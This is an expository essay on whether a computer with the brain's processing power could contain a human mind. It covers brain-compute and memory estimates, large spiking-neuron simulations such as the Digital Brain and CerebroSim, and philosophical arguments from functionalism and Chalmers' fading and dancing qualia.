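# Whether a machine with a human brain's processing power can contain a human mind, and how one could be read out

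## What would count as a human mind in a machine

Mind uploading is the proposal to copy a person's mind out of their brain and into a computer. Researchers call the technical side of it whole brain emulation: they would scan one particular brain in fine detail, build a software model from the scan, and run the model on a computer, where it should behave essentially as the brain did. Nobody has managed this for a human being. But computers have become so fast that some of them rival estimates of the brain's processing power, meaning the number of elementary operations a system performs each second, and that invites a short argument:

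1. A human brain produces a mind by computing.
2. This computer performs as many operations a second as a human brain.
3. So this computer could hold a human mind.

If "could" means that the computer would hold a mind once someone gave it the right program, the argument depends mostly on premise 1, which is a contested philosophical thesis. If it means that the computer would hold a mind as soon as someone switched it on, the argument fails, because a machine's speed doesn't determine what it does.

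### Where the argument comes from

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) replaced the question whether machines can think with a test of whether a digital computer, answering typed questions, could pass for a human being. He thought the problem was "mainly one of programming" rather than speed, since parts of the machines of his day already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells. In the 1960s the American philosopher Hilary Putnam proposed a theory of mind that suited such machines, in which a mental state like pain depends on how a system is organised and not on its chemistry. The roboticist Hans Moravec later proposed a way to move an existing mind into a machine. In *After Life* (Moravec, 1989), adapted from his 1988 book *Mind Children*, a robot surgeon models the top layer of a conscious patient's brain in software and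 lets the patient switch back and forth between tissue and model. Once the patient notices no difference, the surgeon removes the tissue and goes on to the next layer, until the skull is empty. People often retell this as a replacement of single neurons, as the computer scientist Marcus Maloof does in *Is the mind more than the brain?* Moravec's surgeon removes larger pieces in both this account and another version, *Dualism Through Reductionism*, where the pieces are clumps of about 100 neurons.

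### Some words for brains and computers

A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other cells and sends out its own. It signals mainly by spikes, brief electrical pulses that travel along its fibre. The fibre meets other neurons at junctions called synapses, where a spike makes the receiving neuron more or less likely to produce a spike of its own. Synapses grow stronger or weaker with use, and neuroscientists think these changes store much of what a person learns.

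A program is a list of instructions that a computer stores in its memory and follows. A system's state is everything about it at a given moment that affects what it will do next. Turing's example is a wheel that clicks a third of the way round every second unless a lever holds it still, with a lamp that lights in one of the wheel's three positions. The state is the wheel's position, and a short table can list what the wheel and lamp will do for each position and lever setting. A computer is the same kind of machine with vastly more states.

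### Capacity, organisation, contents and experience

To decide whether a machine contains a human mind, we need to establish four things, and people who argue from processing power have usually established only part of one.

Capacity means enough operations per second and enough memory. A new laptop with an empty disk has enough capacity for strong chess, but it can't play until someone installs a chess program. The computer beside the patient in Moravec's imagined operating room is likewise "lacking only a program to run". *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes real simulations on large clusters of graphics processors that approach the scale of a human brain, with simplified neurons. But the largest piece of human brain that anyone has imaged finely enough to see its synapses is about one cubic millimetre, so the wiring in those simulations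 was not a copy of any person's.

A machine must have enough memory to hold a program, but if it lacks speed, it can still run the program slowly. A shortfall in operations per second is therefore weaker evidence against a mind than it looks, because the machine may still contain a mind that runs slowly.

A machine has the right functional organisation if its parts affect one another and respond to inputs in the pattern that makes a human mind work, whatever the parts are made of. It could have this organisation without having any particular person's memories, just as two phones of the same model run the same software but hold different people's messages. Turing separated an adult mind into its initial state at birth, its education, and its other experience. He hoped that a child's brain would turn out to be like a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank pages, so that programmers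 could create a child's mind and teachers could do the rest.

Contents are a particular person's memories, skills and dispositions. The phone comparison makes the distinction between contents and organisation look a little sharper than it is. A phone stores its messages separately from its software, but a brain seems to store memories in the same synapses that do its processing, so a sufficiently detailed description of one brain's organisation would include its contents. In practice, the distinction is between what human brains have in common and what differs from one to another. A machine could reproduce what they have in common without being any particular person.

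A system has experience, or consciousness, if there is something it is like to be that system. A person in dreamless sleep keeps all their memories and character traits but, as far as anyone can tell, feels nothing. A neuroscientist interviewed in Discover's *The Connected Brain* gives a waking example, a driver who gets home absorbed in a problem from work, having steered, braked and accelerated without being aware of it. This example is weaker because the driver may have been aware of the road at each moment and forgotten it straight afterwards, and was in any case conscious of the problem from work. Both cases show that memories and skilled processing can be present without the experience that usually accompanies them, but not that an entire waking human mind could run with no experience at all.

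Turing knew this objection from the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who had said in 1949 that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet from emotions it felt. Turing answered that nobody can check another person's feelings from the inside either, and that we politely assume everyone thinks. He allowed that consciousness was mysterious but did not think anyone had to solve the mystery before asking how a machine would do in his test. That may be right for his question, but it is harder to accept when the question is whether a machine contains a human mind, because many people would say that a mind without experience lacks what they most wanted to preserve.

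### Simulation and emulation

Organisation is the requirement that needs the most exact definition, and the field took its definition from Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a technical roadmap from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. A simulation matches a system's outward results. An emulation also reproduces the internal causes of those results, at some suitable level of description. They put this in symbols as well. Let a system have a state *x* that changes under inputs *I* by a rule *f*, and let it produce outputs *O* by a rule *g*:

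x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

A second system, with state *X*, update rule *F* and output rule *G*, simulates the first if it produces the same outputs, within some tolerance, when both start in matching states and receive the same inputs. It emulates the first if, in addition, relabeling the states of one system, one for one, as states of the other makes *F* the same rule as *f*.

Turing's wheel shows how strict the added requirement is that states pair off one for one. Suppose an engineer builds a wheel with six positions instead of three, lights the lamp at two opposite positions, and keeps the lever and the one-second click. If both wheels start in matching positions and their levers are moved in the same way, their lamps will always behave identically. But six states cannot pair off one for one with three, so the new wheel only simulates the old one, even though nobody could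 discover this by watching the lamp.

The definition is too demanding if applied strictly to brains. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so the smallest initial difference between the copy and the original eventually makes them behave differently. They suggest a looser standard, which requires only that the model's errors be smaller than the noise already present in the brain. The copy then does something the original might well have done.

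Zanichelli and colleagues keep the distinction and say more explicitly that the match holds at a chosen level of biophysical detail. Their example is a language model trained on a person's diary. It can imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly, but the diary holds far too little information to specify the brain that produced it. If asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, the language model will most likely invent something plausible, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. A faithful emulation would also misremember some events, as people do, but it would make the person's own mistakes, from the same causes. Moravec's proposal for the squeamish, a computer worn like spectacles that monitors its owner for years and learns to imitate them well enough to fool friends on the phone, has the same weakness, though it would have much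 more data to learn from.

Software that emulates an old games console reproduces the bits in the console's memory and leaves out the electric currents in its chips. This "chosen level" works because the currents affect the game only through the bits. Sandberg and Bostrom have to assume that the brain also has such a level, somewhere between atoms and whole regions, below which the details stop mattering for what happens above. They call this scale separation, and they accept that whole brain emulation is infeasible without it.

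### Computational functionalism

Computational functionalism is the view that having a mind consists in performing the right computation, whatever physical system performs it. Premise 1 of the opening argument needs a view this strong, because someone could accept that neurons compute, and that their computing explains how people recognise faces and plan journeys, but still hold that a mind also needs living tissue or some other physical property of brains that a computer lacks.

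The classic statement is *The nature of mental states* (Putnam, 1975; first published in 1967), which proposes that pain is "a functional state of a whole organism". Putnam explains this by imagining a machine table for the organism, like the table for Turing's wheel but larger. For every combination of an internal state and a full set of sensory inputs, the table gives the probability of each next state and of each movement the organism might make. It identifies a state purely by what leads to it and what follows from it, so two creatures with quite different chemistry can be in the same state.

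Putnam argues for this mainly by comparing it with the rival theory that pain is a physical and chemical state of the brain. On the rival theory, mammals, reptiles, octopuses and any alien that can feel pain must all be in the same physical state whenever they are in pain. The same must hold for every other psychological state. The theory would be refuted if an octopus and a mammal shared even one psychological state, such as hunger, while their brains did chemically different things, and Putnam thought it overwhelmingly probable that there is such a state.

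Putnam's comparison of octopuses and mammals is a good argument against tying minds to one kind of brain, but a weaker one for minds in computers. Both animals have neurons, and what they share could be functional and still depend on something that only living cells do. Putnam also observes that people identify hunger and thirst by behaviour, so it is unsurprising that these states match functional organisation. A critic will reply that sorting states this way leaves out experience. Putnam concedes that his hypothesis is vague about which organisation a creature needs in order to feel pain, and that every physical thing counts as some machine of the kind he describes under some description. A defender must therefore explain implementation, the relation between a physical system and a computation when the system really performs it.

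How much the dispute matters depends on what one wants from the machine. Sandberg and Bostrom hold that an emulation could reproduce a person's behaviour, even well enough to take over their job, and that this claim needs no strong metaphysical assumption. They have to assume that different physical systems can realise the same mental state only when they turn to experience.

### Three claims about the machine

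The claim that a machine contains a human mind can mean three things. The weakest version is that the machine has a mind that perceives, learns, remembers and reasons as people do, without resembling anyone in particular. A stronger version is that it has a particular person's memories and character. The strongest is that it is that person, so someone whose body died during the brain scan would have survived.

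Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish several levels of success in brain emulation. A "species generic" emulation shows the full range of human behaviour and can learn whatever a human can. An "individual" emulation retains most of one person's memories and skills, and its activity resembles that of the original brain more than that of any other brain. If the original is an animal, someone who knew it should be able to recognise the emulation. A "personal identity" emulation is a continuation of the original person, which someone about to be scanned could rationally care about as their own future. Having experiences is a separate level. They say it is not obvious how these higher levels relate to one another or whether success at the lower levels would guarantee them.

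The possibility of copying shows the difference between having a person's memories and being that person. One scan could start two machines with the same childhood memories, and within a day they would be leading separate lives. Further work on capacity, organisation or contents would not settle which of them, if either, the original person has become.

The engineering literature mostly addresses the behavioural side of the two weaker claims. Sandberg and Bostrom leave out social role, experience and identity, which they consider too poorly understood, and Zanichelli and colleagues set aside consciousness and the preservation of personality. So when an engineer calls whole brain emulation feasible, that does not yet mean the emulation would be conscious or preserve the person's identity, which most people would want to know before being scanned.

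### Two senses of reading out

People also use "reading out a mind" for two different jobs. One is to extract a mind's structure from a brain so that it can run somewhere else. The other is to find out what a running mind is thinking or what it remembers. This second job requires a decoder, which is a rule or trained model that translates the physical states of a brain or machine into a description of their content.

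People could extract a mind without being able to decode it, just as they can photocopy a book in a language they cannot read. Sandberg and Bostrom's approach depends on copying the brain's parts and the local rules by which they interact, without first understanding the whole system. They think it entirely possible to know every component and connection and still have no insight into how these produce intelligence or consciousness. Turing similarly expected the teacher of a learning machine to be largely ignorant of what went on inside it, though able to predict its behaviour to some extent.

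Moravec writes that the owner of a transferred mind could read out its program and then examine and improve it, but he passes over the difficulty of examining it. Reading out the program would be easy, since it is a file, whereas finding the memory of a particular afternoon in that file is a separate research problem. A person can also learn part of what is in a friend's mind without copying any of it, by asking what the friend is thinking and getting an honest answer.

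## Measuring a machine against the brain's processing power and memory

The second premise of the opening argument compares a computer with a brain by operations per second. For computers, engineers usually count floating-point operations per second, or FLOP/s, where one operation adds or multiplies two numbers. A brain doesn't do arithmetic in that sense, so nobody can count its FLOP/s directly. Instead, people estimate how many FLOP/s a computer would need to do the brain's work. The estimates differ enormously, mostly because people define that work differently.

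### Counting spikes at synapses

The simplest estimate of the brain's processing power multiplies the number of synapses by how often a spike reaches each one and by how many operations a computer needs to work out the effect of that spike.

The estimates that Zanichelli and colleagues collected put the human brain at between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion synapses (10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵). In recordings from human cortex and hippocampus, most of them from patients, neurons often average between 0.5 and 4 spikes a second at rest. The true average may be lower, because electrodes pick up active neurons more easily than silent ones. When a spike arrives at a synapse, the computer has to look up the synapse's strength and add it to a running total for the receiving neuron. That takes one or two operations, or more if the model also tracks how the effect rises and fades. With round numbers near the low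 end:

10¹⁴ synapses × 1 spike per second × 10 operations per spike = 10¹⁵ FLOP/s

Each input could be wrong by a factor of ten. If the average neuron fires once in ten seconds and each spike takes one operation, the total falls to 10¹³ operations per second. With 10¹⁵ synapses and 100 operations per spike, it rises to 10¹⁷.

Simulating the neurons also takes computation, since a neuron's voltage keeps changing between spikes. The common model that needs the least computation, leaky integrate-and-fire, treats the neuron as a leaky store of charge that produces a spike when the charge reaches a threshold. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that it takes 4 to 40 operations per millisecond per neuron, or between 3 × 10¹⁴ and 3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for 86 billion neurons. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which tracks ions flowing through channels in the neuron's membrane, needs from a few hundred to well over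 a thousand operations per millisecond. At a thousand, the neurons alone need about 9 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, so the choice of neuron model can affect the total more than all the synapses together.

Learning requires more computation because the computer must also adjust the strengths of the synapses. One common rule strengthens a synapse if the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one and weakens it if the order is reversed. The computer needs to apply this rule only when a spike occurs. If applying it takes about as much computation as passing the spike on, it doubles the synaptic total, which is a small change compared with the other uncertainties. But if learning depended on a chemical process that the computer had to update continuously, say every tenth of a millisecond at every synapse, this would take 10¹⁸ updates a second even if no neurons fired.

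### Carlsmith's four methods

*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith 2020) describes four ways of estimating the FLOP/s that would match the brain. The calculation above is an example of one of them, the mechanistic method, which estimates the computation needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce its performance. Carlsmith, a philosopher who consulted more than 30 experts for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, finds estimates of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s plausible on this method.

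The functional method starts from a part of the brain whose job artificial systems can already roughly do, such as the retina or the visual cortex, and scales up the computing power those systems use to the size of the whole brain. Carlsmith gives this method less weight because it isn't clear how many FLOP/s a full replacement for either part would need, or what all the functions of the visual cortex are, and because the retina may be unlike the rest of the brain.

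The limit method uses physics to set a ceiling on the computing power needed to match the brain. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature. A brain running on about 20 watts can therefore erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. Converting that limit into a ceiling on FLOP/s requires assuming that the brain erases at least one bit for each operation the computer needs. Carlsmith doesn't consider the method conclusive, but he thinks the true requirement is probably below the ceiling, and he gives less than a 10% chance that matching the brain requires more than 10²¹ FLOP/s.

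The communication method uses the amount of information the brain's parts can send one another as evidence of how much they compute. Carlsmith discusses it only briefly, hoping to encourage others to work on it.

Overall, he thinks 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain, given the right software, which he says may be very hard to create. People often quote the number without mentioning that it refers to task performance. A program that wrote, planned and argued as well as a person would meet his standard even if nothing inside it resembled a brain. A copy of a particular brain has to perform tasks the way that brain does, even where that is wasteful, so it could need far more processing power.

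The judgement also assumes that neither memory nor the speed of the communication network limits the computer. Carlsmith warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have favoured lower figures than their field as a whole.

### Older estimates

Turing's 1950 guess was about storage rather than speed. Estimates of the brain's storage capacity at the time ranged from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ bits. He favoured the low end, and said he would be surprised if a machine needed more than 10⁹ bits to do well in his imitation game. That is 125 megabytes, less than a cheap phone has. Like Carlsmith's figure, this was a guess about what a machine needs to perform a task, in this case conversation.

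Moravec used the functional method, estimating the brain's processing power by scaling up from the retina. By the late 1990s, he estimated that a computer would need about a billion instructions a second to detect edges and motion as well as the retina does. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, which gives 10¹⁴ instructions a second for the whole brain. This method works only if the rest of the brain does about as much computing per gram as the retina.

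In their 2008 roadmap for copying brains, Sandberg and Bostrom made a table of estimates with a row for each level of detail that an emulation might have to include. They estimated that a network of spiking neurons would need about 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, and a model that also included the electrical properties of the cells' membranes about 10²². Zanichelli and colleagues note that the roadmap's estimates for a human brain range from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ FLOP/s for processing power and from 5 × 10¹⁵ to about 10²⁸ bits for storage. Nearly all of this spread comes from not knowing the level below which details stop mattering. So someone could accept both Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for doing what a brain does and the roadmap's 10²² for copying one in some detail.

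### Two figures from one project

Zanichelli and colleagues narrow the range by estimating the computing resources needed for two specific kinds of model. The less demanding one uses leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. The more demanding one divides each neuron into five connected compartments with Hodgkin–Huxley membranes, and its synapses briefly weaken or strengthen with use. Neither includes the lasting synaptic changes that form new memories.

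The project has published two different estimates. The report estimates 0.3 to 4 million FLOP/s and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory per mouse neuron. The accompanying website, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), instead gives totals for whole brains, which imply much higher requirements per neuron. In the table, a PFLOP/s is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and an EFLOP/s is 10¹⁸. The website's per-neuron figure and the report's whole-brain figures are calculated from the published ones, using 70 million neurons for a mouse and 86 billion for a human.

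| | Per neuron | Mouse brain | Human brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report | 0.3–4 million FLOP/s | 0.02–0.28 PFLOP/s | 0.03–0.34 EFLOP/s |
| Website | about 70–140 million FLOP/s | 5–10 PFLOP/s | about 10 EFLOP/s |

The website's estimate of the processing power needed for a human brain is 30 to 390 times the report's, but their memory estimates are similar. At 15 to 30 kilobytes per neuron, 86 billion neurons need 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes), and the website gives 1 to 3 petabytes. Both seem to describe much the same model, with different update rates.

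A computer can run such a model in two ways. A time-based simulation recalculates every neuron and synapse at fixed intervals, typically every 0.1 milliseconds, even when no spike has arrived. An event-driven simulation updates a synapse only when a spike arrives, which Zanichelli and colleagues expect to reduce the computation by a couple of orders of magnitude. The website's counts of mouse synapses work out at about 3,000 per neuron. Updating each of them 10,000 times a second makes 30 million updates per second. At three or four operations per update, that is about 100 million FLOP/s per neuron, which is the website's figure. If the computer updates only the synapses that have received a spike, they need almost no computation. What remains is mostly the computation for the neuron itself, and it falls in the report's range.

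This explanation fits both sets of numbers, but it is an inference. Nobody on the project has explained the difference in either place, and the same split appears in *Building Brains on a Computer*, an essay by the project's leader, Schons. The essay puts a simple neuron at one to ten million operations a second, which makes at most 0.9 EFLOP/s for a human brain, but a footnote gives 10 EFLOP/s.

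Which machines qualify depends on which estimate is used. El Capitan, an American supercomputer, reaches about 1.7 EFLOP/s, which is several times the report's requirement but only about a sixth of the website's. Clusters built for AI reach higher speeds because they compute with less precise numbers, as these estimates assume. The 100,000 chips of xAI's Colossus cluster could in theory exceed 100 EFLOP/s. So if simplified spiking neurons are detailed enough, some existing computers have the brain's processing power by either estimate.

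### Why memory and communication are the tighter limits

A computer can't make up for missing memory by running more slowly, and memory has grown much less than processing power. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, El Capitan has about 42,400 times the processing power of Japan's Earth Simulator of 2004, but only about 540 times the memory. Processing power has roughly tripled every two years, while the speed at which chips can fetch data from memory has grown by a factor of 1.6, and the speed at which they can send data to one another by a factor of 1.4. Engineers call this gap the memory wall.

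One recent graphics processor (GPU) is fast enough to run a model of a whole mouse brain, according to the report's figures. But it has 288 gigabytes of memory and the model needs one to two terabytes, so storing it would take four to seven GPUs. A model of a human brain would fill about 3,500 to 10,000. Schons puts the practical number at 20,000 and expects those GPUs to spend most of their time moving data.

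Synapses take up most of this space. For each one, the computer has to store which neuron it leads to, how strong it is, and how long a spike takes to get there. Identifying one neuron among 86 billion takes 36 or 37 bits, about 4.5 bytes. In the main test of large random networks in *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025) placed 2.53 billion synapses on each 64-gigabyte processor, which leaves room for about 25 bytes per synapse. At that rate, 10¹⁴ synapses need 2.5 petabytes, which is close to the other estimates.

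A machine that splits the brain across thousands of processors also has to send a huge number of tiny messages to scattered addresses, because each neuron sends its spikes to thousands of others, many of them on other processors. Golosio and colleagues consider this traffic the main bottleneck for networks of simple neurons.

A brain simulation can save memory by regenerating its wiring at every time step instead of storing it. Carlsmith mentions that the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich did this because his computer couldn't store the 10,000 terabytes of synaptic strengths his model needed. The method wouldn't work for wiring copied from a brain, but it works for wiring made by a random number generator, which will produce the same wiring again from the same starting number, or seed.

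### The Digital Brain

In 2024 researchers at Fudan University in China published a simulation called the Digital Brain, which had 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses and ran on 14,012 GPUs. Each GPU had 16 gigabytes of memory, for a total of 224 terabytes. That is less than 5 bytes per synapse, barely enough to record where each one leads. Golosio and colleagues report that the Digital Brain doesn't store information about individual synapses.

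The simulation ran 65 to 119 times slower than a living brain, depending on how often the neurons fired. According to Schons, it covered about five minutes of brain time, which would have taken ten hours at the slowest speed. He attributes the slowness mainly to communication between the processors. The average simulated neuron had about 600 synapses, and he thinks living neurons have five to ten times as many.

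The researchers extrapolated the machine's wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain, so it seems fair to ask whether the machine held any of his mind. The scan divided the brain into cubes three millimetres across, each containing about two million neurons at the brain's average density. It could show roughly how strongly one cube connects to another, but not individual synapses.

Some evidence suggests that the model matches the brain at this coarse scale. The researchers tuned it to brain scans they had taken during a visual task, and its activity across the cortex then correlated with the scans at 0.75. This is less impressive than it sounds, because they had adjusted the model to fit recordings of this kind. They also trained it to predict how people would rate emotional images, and its predictions correlated with the real ratings at about 0.66. So a model fitted to averages over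 millions of neurons can capture something about how people react, but neither result required it to contain any person's memories of events.

### CerebroSim

In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) describe a later and larger simulation, with 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses. It ran on 18,432 nodes (linked computers) of LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. These nodes had 11.2 million processor cores in total.

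To build the model, the researchers used MRI data to divide the brain into 19,968 small blocks. They placed 16 billion neurons in the cortex's 18,432 blocks and 70 billion in the remaining 1,536. They used a second kind of scan, which detects bundles of nerve fibres by how water moves along them, to estimate the probability that a neuron in one block connects to a neuron in another. The software then generated synapses at random according to those probabilities and drew their strengths and delays at random from bell-shaped distributions. The model used leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, which random background input kept active.

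The total of 100 trillion synapses is at the bottom of the range for a whole human brain. Zanichelli and colleagues cite one estimate of 164 trillion for the neocortex alone.

The machine sustained 24.44 PFlop/s. That is above Carlsmith's 10¹⁵, but it is only a small part of what the hardware could do on paper:

18,432 nodes × 120.6 trillion FLOP/s per node ≈ 2,220 PFLOP/s
24.44 ÷ 2,220 ≈ 1.1%

Some of the shortfall probably arises because manufacturers' peak speeds include matrix hardware that a brain simulation can't easily keep busy. But most of it seems to come from memory and communication. To deliver a spike, a processor has to fetch scattered synapses from memory and then do very little arithmetic on each. The average message between processes was 357 bytes long, while the network links work best with packets of several thousand bytes, so sending such messages one at a time would use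 about 4% of a link's bandwidth. The researchers wrote software that bundles spikes bound for the same part of the machine and sends some of them early if the brain's own delays leave time. In their tests, the whole simulation performed 59% to 262% better with this software than with standard communication software, using the same neurons and synapses.

CerebroSim's scaling is impressive engineering. When the researchers increased the number of nodes 128-fold and enlarged the model to match, the computing time stayed close to 2,900 seconds. But they don't report how many seconds of brain activity they simulated in that time, so the paper doesn't show how CerebroSim's speed compares with that of a living brain or the Digital Brain.

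The researchers also offer little evidence that their model behaves like a brain. They show the firing of 5,638 neurons from four blocks of the cortex that handles touch, both in a normal setting and in one meant to resemble epilepsy, where the firing is more irregular and clustered. They acknowledge an apparent mismatch between the output of such simulations and real brain scans. The model had no body or task, and it couldn't learn because the researchers kept every synapse fixed. They reasoned that biologists don't yet know enough to set learning rules for a whole brain.

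### Two gigabytes against 59 terabytes

How much of a person could be in this machine? One way to find out is to ask how much information someone would need in order to rebuild its wiring exactly. The main ingredient is the table of connection probabilities between blocks:

19,968 × 19,968 ≈ 4 × 10⁸ numbers
4 × 10⁸ numbers × 4 bytes ≈ 1.6 gigabytes

The number of neurons in each block, the statistics of the circuits inside a block and the random seed add very little to the file's size. So the program and a file of under two gigabytes together specify all 100 trillion synapses.

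For comparison, Thomas Bartol and colleagues estimated in 2015, from the sizes of synapses in a rat's hippocampus, that one synapse can store about 4.7 bits. If human synapses are similar:

10¹⁴ synapses × 4.7 bits ≈ 4.7 × 10¹⁴ bits ≈ 59 terabytes

This is roughly 30,000 times the size of the CerebroSim file, and it covers only the strengths of the synapses, not which neurons they join. The figure could be too high, since some of the variation in strength may be noise or may follow patterns that a program could compress. But even at one bit per synapse, the total would be 12.5 terabytes, thousands of times the size of the file.

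Feng and colleagues don't state outright whether the full run stored its synapses or regenerated them as needed. They built software to regenerate them, which cut memory use to about a fifth in a test on 0.78% of the brain. The nodes had about 106 bytes of memory per synapse, enough for either method. The argument here holds in both cases, because a list that a program can rebuild from a seed and a table contains no information beyond what is in the program, the seed and the table, even if the list fills many terabytes.

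Two gigabytes might be enough to hold a mind. It is more than ten times the storage that Turing thought a machine would need for his imitation game, and perhaps everything a person remembers would fit in a file that size. Size alone is therefore a weak reason to think that CerebroSim has nobody's memories in it. A better reason is that the fine detail of its wiring is random. The table describes bundles of fibres between blocks, and the average block of cortex contains nearly 900,000 neurons. Everything finer came from a random number generator. Running the program again with a different seed would produce a different set of 100 trillion synapses, but the results should be much the same. There is no reason to think that a person would keep their memories if all the synapses in their brain were redrawn at random and only the thick bundles of fibres stayed the same.

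So a machine can run a network with as many neurons as a human brain, at more operations per second than Carlsmith thinks the brain's tasks probably need, without anyone's memories in it. The memories were missing because nobody has ever measured a person's synapses. The nodes that ran CerebroSim had room for that data. They had more than ten petabytes of memory between them, and 59 terabytes would have taken up less than 1% of it.

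## Whether copying the brain's functional organisation would be enough

Suppose somebody measured all of a person's synapses, along with everything else that affects what the brain does, and built a machine that reproduced that person's functional organisation exactly. There is a short argument that this machine would have a mind:

1. A mental state is the kind of state it is because of its causal role, meaning what brings it about and what it brings about in turn.
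2. Different materials can fill the same causal role.
3. The machine has states that fill every causal role that states of the person's brain fill.
4. So the machine has the same mental states as the person.

Premise 1 is functionalism, the view Putnam defended with his example of octopuses. Premise 2 is the thesis of multiple realizability, which, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability*, served as a premise in the most influential argument against identifying mental states with brain states. But Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) warn in *From cacophony to hierarchy* that evidence of several materials filling a role isn't evidence that any material can. We are assuming premise 3 here, but it can be true only if such a machine is possible, and some critics think it isn't.

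Premise 1 is easier to accept for some mental states than for others. Mandelbaum (2022), in *Everything and More*, observes that a state would hardly count as a belief if it wasn't caused by perception, didn't combine with desires to produce behaviour, and was never used in reasoning. It is less obvious that seeing something as green consists in playing such a role.

Mandelbaum asks whether copying a brain's wiring would reproduce its owner's personality, intelligence and experience, and he recommends a healthy scepticism. He grants, for the sake of argument, that every mental event is a physical event. He also doesn't think the lack of a body is a serious obstacle, since engineers who could copy a whole brain could presumably give it substitutes for senses and limbs. He worries that the wiring may not be detailed enough. If the wiring determines what someone believes and wants, copying it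 could produce an artificial intelligence, even if the copy weren't the original person. But if experience depends on the brain's chemistry, a wiring diagram leaves out something essential, and copying a brain molecule for molecule would take far too much information to be feasible soon. So even people who agree that the mind is physical will disagree about emulation if they hold different theories of consciousness.

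### Replacing neurons one at a time

In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers (1995) argues that experience, like behaviour, depends on functional organisation. He specifies a system's functional organisation by listing its components, the states each can be in, and how each component's next state depends on the inputs and on the previous states of all the components. The description must be detailed enough to determine how the system would behave in any situation. He thinks one component per neuron would probably be enough for a brain. His principle of organisational invariance is that two systems with the same organisation at this level of detail have exactly the same kind of experiences when they are in corresponding states.

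The principle concerns what can happen under the actual laws of nature. Chalmers accepts that a silicon copy without experience is conceivable, but this does not show that those laws allow one, since a universe in which Einstein's theory of relativity is false is also conceivable.

To defend the principle, he assumes that it is false and looks at what follows. There could then be a silicon system, Robot, with the same organisation as a conscious person but no experience. He then imagines a series of systems between the person and Robot. In the first, a chip replaces one neuron. It converts incoming electrical and chemical signals into digital ones, computes what the neuron would have done, and converts the result back. In the next, chips replace two neighbouring neurons and exchange digital signals directly. The last system in the series, Robot, has only chips.

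Every system in the series behaves the same way. At a basketball game, they all exclaim about the players' bright red and yellow uniforms. The person has vivid experiences of the colours and Robot has none, so the experience must disappear somewhere along the series. If it disappeared all at once, replacing a single neuron could wipe out someone's whole field of vision, and putting the neuron back would restore it. Chalmers can't disprove this, but no known fundamental law of nature contains such a jump, and it would be arbitrary to place the jump at any particular point, such as when a quarter or half of the neurons have been replaced.

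The alternative is that experience fades gradually. Joe, a system halfway along the series, says he sees bright red uniforms but experiences only a tepid pink. He complains of a throbbing headache but feels only the mildest twinge. Philosophers call such felt qualities qualia, so Chalmers calls this case fading qualia. Joe is rational and attentive, yet he is mistaken about almost everything he experiences. Chalmers finds this very implausible. Experience also fades when people fall asleep, but their functioning changes with it. Some blind patients insist that they can see, but unlike Joe, they have an impairment in how they form beliefs.

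The American philosopher John Searle suggested in 1992 that someone in Joe's position might know what was happening. The patient would want to cry out that they were going blind, but would hear their own voice calmly report a red object. Chalmers answers that no process in the brain would correspond to this horrified thought, because the remaining neurons behave as they always did and the chips do what the neurons they replaced did.

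### Switching between neurons and chips

Fading qualia is an argument against the possibility of a silicon copy with no experience. It doesn't rule out a copy that has different experiences, such as seeing blue where the original sees red. Chalmers argues against that possibility with a second case, dancing qualia.

Suppose that such a copy is possible, and that surgeons turn the brain into the copy in ten equal steps. At least one step must make a noticeable difference to experience, since nobody could get from red to blue in ten unnoticeable steps. The systems before and after that step differ in at most a tenth of their parts but have noticeably different experiences. The surgeons install the silicon version of that tenth in the person's head as a backup, with a switch. When they flip the switch, the chips take over from the neurons, and the person's experience of an apple on the desk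 changes from red to blue. Flipping it back changes the experience to red again. The person is looking at the apple but notices no change, because the chips affect the rest of the brain exactly as the neurons did.

Chalmers finds this much harder to accept than fading qualia, because the change is sudden and the person is paying full attention. The same case also counts against the possibility of a copy with no experience, since the colours would then alternate between vivid and faint.

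Chalmers admits a few gaps in his argument. Surgeons can't swap in a circuit that runs much faster or slower than the brain around it, and the Digital Brain ran at least 65 times slower than a living brain. He would run the experiment on a version of the system with its speed adjusted. The change of speed might by itself alter experience, but he sees little reason to believe that. The argument also doesn't rule out very slight differences in experience, like those between neighbouring shades of dark red, which nobody would notice.

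Chalmers presents neither argument as a proof. An opponent can accept that Joe is possible, or that the colours switch back and forth unnoticed. Chalmers thinks these conclusions are hard to accept, but they may be easier to accept than he suggests. We believe that people notice large changes in their experience because, in ordinary life, such changes come with changes in how the brain functions. In these cases the brain's functioning stays the same by design, so the person couldn't notice a change even if there was one. Chalmers predicts that if someone performed the switching experiment on him, he would report a constant red, and that the evidence would be hard to dispute. But he would give the same report if the red had turned to blue. The report of Moravec's patient, who feels no difference as the surgeon switches between tissue and software, is no better as evidence.

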